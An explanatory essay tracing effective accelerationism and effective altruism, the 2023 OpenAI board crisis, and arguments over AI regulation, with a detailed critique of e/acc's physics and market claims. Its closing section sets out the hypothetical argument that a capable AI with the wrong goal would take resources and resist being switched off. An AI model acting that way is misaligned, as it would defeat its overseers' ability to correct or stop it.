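# Effective accelerationism and its critique of effective altruism in AI policy

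## What are effective altruism and effective accelerationism, and how did they come to clash over AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good. It began around 2009 with a focus on charity for the world's poor, and parts of it have since made the dangers of artificial intelligence a priority. Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") began online in 2022, partly as a joke at EA's expense. Its supporters believe technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible through free markets, with little or no regulation.

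Few people outside Silicon Valley had heard of effective altruism (EA) or effective accelerationism (e/acc) until scandal brought them into the news. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, traced public awareness of EA to the rise and fall of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and of e/acc to the turmoil in November 2023 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. That turmoil also spread the idea that the two movements were fighting for control of AI, though the evidence for this looks weaker now than it did then.

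### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating ethics like a math problem and working out which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. Charities can differ greatly in how much good they do with the same donation, so a donor who cares about results should choose the more effective one, even if another cause is closer to home or more moving.

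Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that effective altruism grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and that its main causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cited, members' average age was about 32, roughly 70% leaned left, and a similar share were men.

Effective altruists came to focus on AI through longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, explained the reasoning in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. If humanity survives the next century or so, it may last for an immense time and spread beyond Earth, so most of the people who could ever live would live in the far future. Someone who wants to help as many people as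 possible should therefore consider how today's choices affect those future people. On this view, the harm of a catastrophe that ended humanity early would go far beyond its death toll, because it would also prevent all later lives.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many longtermists came to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, as a leading source of existential risk. They thought such a system might destroy humanity if its builders failed to give it the right goals, but might make a good future possible if they succeeded. They therefore want safety research to stay ahead of research that makes AI more powerful, and many of them support regulation or a pause in AI development.

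Torres wrote as an opponent and focused on the most far-reaching version of the argument. A person who expects an AI disaster within twenty years can want to prevent it without any theory about distant generations. Torres also noted that many EA members work on poverty or animals and have little interest in AGI, which critics and journalists often overlook. But EA's leading figures and grantmakers did shift toward longtermist causes, and e/acc attacks this part of EA.

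Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous supporter. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Scribner called him EA's standard bearer before the conviction damaged its reputation. The fraud is irrelevant to whether malaria nets save lives or AI is dangerous, but it was the first thing many people learned about EA, and it gave reporters an easy comparison a year later.

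### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, four pseudonymous Twitter users published a newsletter setting out effective accelerationism. The best known wrote as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos, and another as "bayeslord". Beff later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

The founders of effective accelerationism described how it began in a Twitter audio discussion in early 2023. Rough typed notes of the discussion appear in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The founders had met in late-night audio rooms of perhaps five to twenty people and bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety researchers and others they saw as "hall monitors". "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Beff said. So they kept the word "effective" and replaced "altruism" with "accelerationism". Accelerationism,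 an older and darker idea developed by the British philosopher Nick Land, holds that capitalism and technology should intensify until they transform society.

Although effective accelerationism parodies EA, both movements want to maximize something. When asked what "effective" meant, Beff said it meant finding the actions with the highest impact on the growth of civilization. Truthdig compared this with EA's own language about having the greatest impact. The movements disagree about what to maximize and, above all, about whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

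Bayeslord gave a more serious motive in the same discussion. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an influence on longtermism, had published a paper on how civilization might survive very destructive inventions. Bayeslord loosely summarized it as recommending a world government with universal surveillance and predictive policing. Bayeslord also recalled that people like Bankman-Fried seemed to be gaining power and pushing politics in a certain direction. If that memory is accurate, suspicion of EA's political influence was part of e/acc from the start, months before FTX failed. However, Bayeslord was speaking after the collapse, so hindsight may have shaped the account.

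In July 2022, Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* turned the joke into a doctrine that starts from the thermodynamics of life and ends by praising free markets. It targeted "anti-AGI factions of EA", which Beff associated with over-regulation, a narrower group than the name "effective accelerationism" suggests.

The public alarm about AI that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 turned effective accelerationism from a Twitter in-joke into a cause. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement warning of a risk of extinction from AI. Technologists who thought their industry had become too timid now had a name for the opposite attitude. In September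 The Irish Times (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles.

It is hard to tell how much of the doctrine these investors accepted, since anyone can add a tag to a profile. In the early 2023 discussion, Andreessen, who would publish a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, said he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He then said that he thought society suffers from stagnation and needs more growth and more technology as fast as possible, and asked whether that was e/acc. Beff replied "Nailed it", although Andreessen's description had not mentioned thermodynamics.

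On December 1, 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest, and Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name the next day. He also had a business interest in AI, having co-founded Extropic, a startup that designs AI hardware, in 2022. By the end of December, he was defending the movement under his own name on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he also defended billionaires, Fortune (2023) reported.

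### The OpenAI board crisis

By then e/acc had already made headlines. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and the business was still under the control of a nonprofit board with a duty to see that AI benefited humanity. The board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Helen Toner, a think-tank researcher; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

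The board told the public little more than that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Employees revolted, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, pushed for his return. He was back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

Reporters looked for a motive for the firing, and EA was the obvious candidate. Platformer pointed out in *OpenAI's alignment problem* that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the movement. Fortune (2023) quoted Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication". Andreessen also commented quickly, and Lichtenberg (2023), writing two days after the firing, placed him among accelerationists and doomers. The timing drew further attention to EA, because FTX had failed the previous November. Roberts (2023),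 in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that for the second year running a celebrated startup with a founder named Sam had blown up.

The accelerationist label never fitted Altman well. Torres doubted in Truthdig that he was a "full-blown accelerationist", because he had publicly asked for government regulation of AI. The open supporters of e/acc were mostly outside observers.

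Those involved have since given a different account of the causes. A few weeks later, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision to fire Altman was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (The Decoder, *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI*). As examples, she said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*) and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

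OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed witnesses and reviewed 30,000 documents. They attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust between him and the directors. The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024) reports that the causes they ruled out included worries about product safety and the pace of development. According to OpenAI's published summary, the board had acted within its powers but in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and his conduct "did not mandate removal".

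Both OpenAI and Toner had a stake in how the firing was seen. OpenAI wrote its summary while keeping Altman on, and Toner had a reputation to repair. But they were on opposite sides of the dispute, so their agreement that the firing was not an attempt to slow AI down is better evidence than the guesses people made in November 2023.

Sworn testimony supports this. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the process began when Sutskever came to her with concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. *Sam Altman defends himself as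 a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports both witnesses' testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been considering the matter for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

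Quartz (2026) reported that Altman denied being dishonest and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". The jury rejected Musk's suit that May, but it was judging Musk's claims against the company, so the verdict does not settle why the board removed Altman.

Safety cannot be ruled out as a factor in Altman's firing. Murati also testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Directors cannot oversee safety if the chief executive misreports the safety process, so a complaint about candor can also be a complaint about safety. Toner also said during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be "consistent with the mission". Few ordinary corporate directors would say that, though by her account she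 was responding to intimidation by a lawyer.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to EA-linked groups, also treated the board as an EA project. He told Semafor in *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) that the crisis exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". EA probably influenced how the board understood its job, but the evidence that it caused the firing is thin. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *New Things Have Come To Light*, arguing that Altman's side made EA a scapegoat to hide Altman's misdeeds and never stopped doing so.

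### Two disputes over policy

The quarrel has since moved from one company's boardroom to government, where it has split into two disputes. One is about the goal of AI policy. In 2025 US officials adopted the goal of winning as large a share of the world AI market as possible. They hope other countries will buy the "American AI stack", meaning US-made chips, cloud services, models and applications treated as one export. Market share is a country's or company's part of world use or sales of AI chips, models or applications, and the figure depends heavily on which of these you count.

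The rival aim is cautious governance, meaning rules or commitments that make AI developers test, disclose, limit or delay powerful systems because of their risks. The two aims can coexist up to a point. A company required to publish test results would not necessarily lose customers, but it might lose many if it had to delay a system by a year. According to Scribner's summary, the Trump administration argues that the safety worldview would put the United States at risk of falling behind China.

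The other dispute is over whether EA's donors, and the people whose careers they supported, have too much influence over AI policy. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organizations, and in September 2026 officials began attacking EA by name. Some critics also suspect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape rules to serve their own interests.

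People in both disputes use labels loosely, including the insults "doomer", for someone who warns of AI catastrophe, and "decel", short for decelerationist, for someone who wants AI slowed. They use "effective altruist" and "e/acc" just as loosely. An official can want American companies to dominate the market without following e/acc or having heard of Beff Jezos. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the AI company Anthropic, have never identified as effective altruists, although Time magazine found deep EA ties among its early staff and funders. Fearing AI doesn't make someone an effective altruist either. In a Politico poll that Forlini cited, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

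## What does effective accelerationism argue, and do its arguments hold?

The founding text of effective accelerationism is a set of hurried notes. Verdon told Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he and bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* during his last two weeks of vacation before he started Extropic. The notes still add up to an argument. Put in order, Beff claimed that:

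1. Life arose through "dissipative adaptation", a process that the physicist Jeremy England describes, in which matter rearranges itself so as to draw energy from its surroundings.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy able to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Evolution and intelligence are special cases of this process. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources in the same way.
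4. Capitalism moves resources to the meta-organisms that make good use of them, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Regulators cannot steer a system this complex, and when they try they reduce the variety it needs in order to adapt.
6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and let markets work out what to do with new technology, including AI.

### What the physics establishes

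The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived an exact relation between the heat a process gives off and the odds of seeing it run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that releases heat equal to 10 kT is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as its exact reverse. Two years earlier, Christopher Jarzynski found a related equality, which lets physicists calculate the free-energy difference between two states from repeated measurements of the work done in driving a system from one to the other. Both results are sound, and neither is specific to life.

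Crooks compared the likelihood of a path with that of its reverse, but Beff's argument requires a comparison between different futures. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes this objection to dissipative adaptation, an idea it calls "still somewhat controversial". It argues that paths that absorb work are likelier than their reversals, but not necessarily likelier than other paths from the same starting point. For example, a falling egg is far more likely to smash than a smashed egg is to reassemble, but we can't infer from this whether an egg on the counter will fall or be cooked.

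England and his colleagues did try to compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles that exchanges heat with its surroundings while some outside force keeps doing work on it. They asked whether particles that start in state A are more likely to end up in state B or state C, and arrived at an expression with four terms:

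ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the state, so disordered states have an advantage. R is the chance of going back to A when the outside force runs in reverse, and it is high when there are few barriers. Ψ is the average heat released during the transition, in units of kT. Φ accounts for how much that heat varies from one transition to the next.

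Beff's second claim uses only Ψ. But Perunov and colleagues warned that their theory does not predict that the path with the highest average heat release will be the most likely, because Φ can rise along with Ψ and cancel it. Much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycling through the same states. They claim only that, "all things being equal," among outcomes that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, the likely ones are those that form by reliably releasing a lot of heat.

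They illustrated this with a single particle in the middle of a row of three sites. With equal barriers on both sides, it is as likely to hop left as right. They then made the energy of the left-hand site and its barrier rise and fall together, timed to keep the chance of hopping back the same from either side. If the barrier is ten times the thermal energy, a leftward hop is, by their formulas, about 148 times as likely as a rightward one at the best moment in the cycle, and about 27 times as likely on average. The leftward hops also release heat. The effect is real and can be large, but they had to hold everything else fixed to isolate it.

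England has been more careful with the idea than his admirers have. He wrote in a 2015 paper that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", since the reality is more complicated. A commenter quoted that paper under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

That essay, posted on the forum LessWrong, is the most thorough test of e/acc's physics. It identifies no mistakes in England's derivation but questions whether it predicts much. The derivation requires an outside source of work. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known source, so the result gives no reason to talk about what the universe favors. Even for planets, heat release is a poor guide to life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. Sunlight becomes heat whether it lands on bare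 soil or a tree. Whether life appears depends on the chemistry, which is in the terms that Beff dropped and which nobody can calculate for a whole planet.

If success were measured by how much free energy is turned into entropy, living things would count for almost nothing. The essay cites a 2010 estimate by the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Chas Egan, in which the cosmic event horizon (the limit beyond which light can never reach us) and black holes account for nearly all the entropy in the observable universe. Stars contribute about 44 orders of magnitude less than the largest source. Dropping nutrients into a black hole would create more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however long the bacteria multiplied.

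Some writers rely on a broader principle, that open systems evolve to dissipate energy as fast as they can. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), for example, warns that the growth of computing could overload the biosphere, but gives "an unequivocal no" to halting that growth, on the grounds that it is a physical imperative. Physicists have not settled whether any such principle exists. *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System* (2009) reports criticism that one derivation may hold only near equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them. If so, that derivation would not apply to organisms or economies, which are far from equilibrium.

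The physics supports only a modest claim, that matter under a steady outside drive can, under the right conditions, settle into arrangements tuned to that drive, even if nothing in it reproduces. It doesn't support any forecast about companies or AI.

### Can a physical tendency tell us what to do?

Even if the physics were as strong as Beff thought, his conclusion would still need a premise about value, because no set of facts about what tends to happen implies what ought to happen. The philosopher David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century. A reader who commented under Beff's post illustrated it with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil, and who spends the visit explaining the nitrogen cycle. The doctor's advice would be terrible even if the science were flawless.

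Beff's notes contain such a premise, though it is easy to miss. Beff first writes that matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the "will of the universe" passage he writes that civilizations turn free energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity and utility isn't, so replacing one with the other adds the value judgment that the physics was supposed to supply.

In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" based on the same physical quantity. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes it: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Ostwald called for thrift, while Beff wanted civilization to find and consume ever more energy, and thermodynamics can't show which of them is right.

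It is also odd to campaign for the inevitable. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares it to falling from an airplane, when nobody can choose whether to obey gravity. Verdon told Manifold that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", yet he also said that without a movement like his the outcomes would have been "pretty bad". He can reconcile these claims by saying that progress is inevitable only in the long run and politics affects the short run, and he did allow for "fluctuations". But AI policy happens in the short run, where by his own account people can choose and need reasons for their choices.

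Hsu recorded that conversation for a documentary and released it as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. In it Verdon developed his ethic further, proposing to measure progress by how much free energy a civilization captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. The Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by their energy use, is based on the same idea. Verdon contrasted this measure with hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He associated that view with EA but admitted he didn't know whether all effective altruists hold it. He argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist, and that people who maximize the signal end up with slot machines and drugs, so it would be better to aim at persistence directly.

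This argument has some force against crude hedonism, since pain did evolve partly as a warning. But a feeling's origin doesn't determine its value, and a civilization could capture enormous amounts of energy while everyone in it was miserable. Verdon said that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. Yet when he explained why AI is worth having, he appealed to the ordinary human reasons that his metric was meant to replace. He talked about longer lives, better health and a higher quality of life, and he wanted to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way.

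Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" offers a better argument. It combines a goal nearly everyone shares, survival, with the factual claim that those who slow down lose out to those who don't, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. The factual claim is the weak part. Verdon himself described a trade-off in which a species that never changes becomes unfit and dies out, but one that changes very quickly loses its connection to what it was. If both are ways of not surviving, his framework favors some intermediate speed and gives no reason to think that this is the fastest speed available.

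### Capitalism as intelligence, and the debt to Nick Land

A footnote in Beff's notes credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The "accelerationism" in e/acc's name also comes from Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He described capitalism as a runaway process heading for a technological singularity, and he was openly hostile to putting humans at the center of things. He later became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary movement, which opposes democracy and equality.

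Accelerationism also had a left wing. Benjamin Noys, a critic who says he coined the term, defines it in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) as a cultural movement that embraced technology to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". He thinks little of that movement remains. E/acc kept the enthusiasm for technology but agreed with Land that capitalism drives acceleration and is not a stage to get past.

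Verdon still willingly acknowledges his debt to Land. He told Manifold that he is "Landian" in the sense that he believes capitalism is "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He limited the point to capitalism, and it has some merit even for people who don't share Land's politics. Markets do process information. When a crop fails, its price rises, and millions of people change what they buy without anyone telling them to.

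But an intelligent system can be very good at reaching a bad goal. Markets respond to what people will pay for, so the rich influence them more than the poor do, and people harmed by a sale they take no part in have no influence. Calling the process intelligent doesn't show that its results are good, much as building a highly capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will do what its builders want.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

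Beff wanted more than a comparison with evolution, so the notes cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Beff's version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so a society that wants to adapt must keep its variety.

For example, suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0, meaning that each member leaves one offspring on average, and half has a fitness of 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1. Each type lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If offspring inherit their parent's type, the fitter type makes up 1.2/2.2 of the next generation, about 54.5%, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The increase is the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. If the two fitnesses were 0.8 and 1.4 instead, the mean would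 still be 1.1, but the variance would be 0.09 and the mean would rise by about 0.08 in one generation, nine times as much.

So variety does speed up selection, but only under conditions that matter for Beff's argument. Offspring must inherit the differences, so variety that comes from luck contributes nothing. The environment must also stay the same, or the types that do well today may do badly later. Selection also reduces variance. In the first example, the fitter type makes up about 97% of the population after twenty generations, and the variance has fallen to a tenth of what it was. An unregulated market can lose variety in the same way if the leading firm takes over the others. Verdon recognizes this danger. He said that even Elon Musk needs competitors, and that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. But that is a reason to care how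 a market is structured, and leaving it alone may not keep it varied.

The larger difficulty is that "fitness" does not measure welfare. In Fisher's theorem, it is a count of descendants. In a hospital full of antibiotics, resistant bacteria are fitter than other bacteria, and patients are worse off as a result. For a company, the nearest equivalent is growth or profit. That often goes with human welfare, since people tend to buy what is good for them, but slot machines and "brain rot" on TikTok have also done very well in the market, and Verdon gave both as examples of where the pursuit of pleasure leads. He also compared people who seek power over AI to parasites, but parasites are very successful in evolutionary terms.

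### Does it matter whether the future is human?

In the notes, Beff wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...". He argued that consciousness would have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and that working on this was one of the best ways to help civilization grow. He thought caring only about a human future would one day look as parochial as believing that the Sun goes around the Earth.

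One worry is that the machines might be intelligent but feel nothing, in which case a universe full of them would contain no one to enjoy it. Beff dismissed this in one sentence, claiming that such "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. The notes give no evidence for that, and it is hard to see what the evidence could be, since nobody knows what consciousness does for the creatures that have it. If the claim is wrong, the process Beff wanted to speed up could replace beings whose lives matter with machines that feel nothing.

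On Manifold, Hsu asked Verdon about people who are attached to their "ape body" and don't care how impressive its replacement is. Verdon sympathized and said he wanted humans and machines to live in symbiosis. He also expected AI to help people improve their own genes. Yet he said that "anything that can happen will happen", including machines with no ties to humans, and that he was at peace with every path.

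This means the quarrel with EA is about more than how likely AI is to destroy humanity, a question that evidence could in principle settle. Someone who would accept machine successors has less to lose from human extinction than someone who would not, so two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what to do. Most people have never been asked to give up their allegiance to the biological substrate, and a policy that depends on their doing so needs their consent. Beff would not accept every kind of extinction either, since an AI that killed everyone and then did nothing interesting would also be a failure by e/acc's standards.

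### The version for investors

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) kept e/acc's conclusions but left out the thermodynamics. Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay on the firm's website on October 16, 2023. He listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints" and included Land and the economist Friedrich Hayek further down. He borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets but reversed Land's view of it, arguing that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" because it works for us.

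Andreessen's standard was human prosperity rather than free energy. He argued that growth makes people better off and that technology is the only source of growth without a natural limit. He wanted intelligence and energy to become so cheap that most goods would cost next to nothing, and the Earth's population to grow to 50 billion or more. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, he called innovation "inherently philanthropic". Investors understandably liked this argument, which implied that rich people were already doing good by investing the money effective altruists urged them to give away. The firm still promotes the essay, and on January 1, 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about it as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

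The change makes the case much easier to test. If the point of technology is to make people better off, a technology that made them worse off would be bad, and whether AI would do that is a question of evidence. Andreessen's evidence was the record of past inventions, such as vaccines, electric lighting and the crops of the Green Revolution. That record is impressive, but the 2% figure is an average over past innovations, so it can't show that any particular one is safe. Vaccines are also an awkward example for him, since governments require years of trials before anyone can sell one.

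Andreessen rejected that kind of caution. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among hostile ideas, and also named regulatory capture as an enemy. He was harshest about the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Nuclear power was his best example. Countries that chose not to build reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths an AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He is right that delay has victims, though they are hard to see. But he and EA disagree about whether delay would have more victims than a faster rollout, and the manifesto assumes that it would.

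### The argument from dispersed knowledge

The best argument in both texts doesn't depend on physics and goes back to Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Each person knows something about their own work, customers and neighborhood, and could not write most of it down. Prices let them coordinate anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though few of them need to know why. Andreessen called the planners' problem the "Knowledge Problem" and described the market as a "discovery machine".

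Beff made a similar case in engineering terms. He argued that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, and that information loses detail at every level it passes through before reaching them. Even total surveillance wouldn't fix this, because people would still have to simplify the results to understand them. And if one office controls everything, anyone who corrupts that office gains the same control. In 2026 Verdon compared markets to many walkers exploring a landscape. Some get lost, but together they find routes that no single planner would have tried.

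AI suits this argument unusually well because it is a general tool, and no one knew in advance what it would be good for. Doctors, programmers and teachers find out by trying it on their own problems. A licensing board would have to judge those uses before anyone had tried them. It would hear about every harm from something it had allowed, but almost never about the benefit of something it had blocked. Its errors would also affect everyone at once, whereas a company's bad bet mostly hurts that company, and its rivals learn from it. The argument also applies to safety. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliable, and researchers are more likely to find out if many groups can try different methods on good models than if only a few approved laboratories work on it.

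This is a strong case against a central authority that decides which AI systems people may build and what they may do with them, but a weaker one against general rules. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a ban on certain poisonous substances was compatible with competition, since it applies to everybody alike and leaves people free to find other ways of making things. The government can require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results without knowing which applications will succeed.

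Dispersed knowledge can even be a reason for such rules. The developer knows more about its model than its customers or neighbors do, and may have reasons not to share what it knows. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers know and care about, so if a model makes it easier to attack a hospital's computers, and neither the company nor the attacker pays for the damage, the price won't reflect that damage.

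### Harms that cannot be undone

Trial and error works when people can recover from the errors. A failed restaurant closes and its cooks find other jobs. Fisher's theorem rests on the same assumption, because the losers drop out and the descendants of the winners take their place. If one experiment can wipe out the whole population, no winners are left to replace the losers.

Some decisions about AI are hard to reverse even when they don't lead to extinction. One is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy them. Verdon favors open models because nobody can take them away, but that also means the developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

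Hsu put the objection directly to Verdon on Manifold, suggesting that safety advocates would accept as much variety as possible provided the chance of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He argued that disruptive innovation comes from extreme events, so eliminating them would eliminate breakthroughs too, and that a rigid system breaks when its environment changes.

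Crude restrictions remove good surprises along with bad ones, but people often accept that trade-off. Virologists do ambitious work behind airlocks, and investors buy insurance. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular. Verdon compared the safety advocates to people who keep their savings out of the stock market and never grow rich. When total loss is possible, that comparison supports the safety advocates. A bet that pays a 50% profit 95% of the time and otherwise takes everything gains 42.5% on average. Yet someone who stakes their entire savings on it twenty times in a row has about a 36% chance of having any money left.

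Verdon also replied that thinking about disaster helps to cause it. This is "hyperstition", Land's word for an idea that makes itself come true. Verdon's example was laboratories that study dangerous viruses to prevent an outbreak and then let a virus escape. That can happen, and AI companies that train models to find security flaws run a similar risk. But as a general rule, the argument would also stop engineers from considering how a bridge might collapse.

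Verdon made a stronger argument when he pointed out that caution also risks irreversible harm. A civilization that stopped advancing might one day meet an asteroid it could not deflect. More urgently, he and Hsu argued that nobody can control AI without controlling it everywhere, since any country left out would race ahead. That would take a world government with power over every computer, and the people who most wanted power would be the most likely to run it. Verdon said he would rather die than live under it. A permanent tyranny enforced by AI would be about as hard to undo as anything short of extinction, and people who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI need an answer to this. The argument is much weaker against rules that require companies to test and report, and many countries already impose such rules on drugs and aircraft without a world government.

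Verdon's own position softened a little later in the same interview, when he said that he used to favor pure decentralization but now thinks "a balance is important". He reasoned that because little information reaches the top, the top should exert little control. His model was the Federal Reserve, which steers a vast economy mainly by setting one interest rate. He could imagine some similar regulation of AI, but he wants none until people "figure out" how the technology really works. Others cite the same ignorance as a reason to go slowly, and it supports Verdon's side only if people can fix the mistakes they make while learning.

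## Why do effective altruists favour caution, and when is caution worth its cost?

Effective altruists who worry about AI doubt that people could fix every mistake they make with it. They argue that:

1. AI that outperforms people at almost everything may cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.
2. Companies competing to build it will take bigger risks than are good for everyone else, because other people would bear most of the loss.
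3. A modest delay, or some outside oversight, would make the catastrophe less likely and would be worth its cost.

The fear of extinction starts from an argument about goals. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better with more resources, and worse if somebody switches it off. So a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to take resources that people need and to resist being stopped. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence". Landau-Taylor (2025), who criticises the argument in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, listed what else must be true. People must be able to build such a system with current methods, it must be vastly more powerful than they are, and it must be unfriendly unless someone does very difficult work to make it otherwise. He rated the premises from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven".

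Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes the dangers seriously but distrusts predictions from first principles, because AI systems keep surprising the people who build them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) replied that if Amodei's experience gives him reason to expect a better outcome, he owes everyone an explanation of it. Nobody has shown that the risk is large, but the case for caution depends only on whether the risk outweighs the losses from waiting, and even a small chance that everyone dies might be enough.

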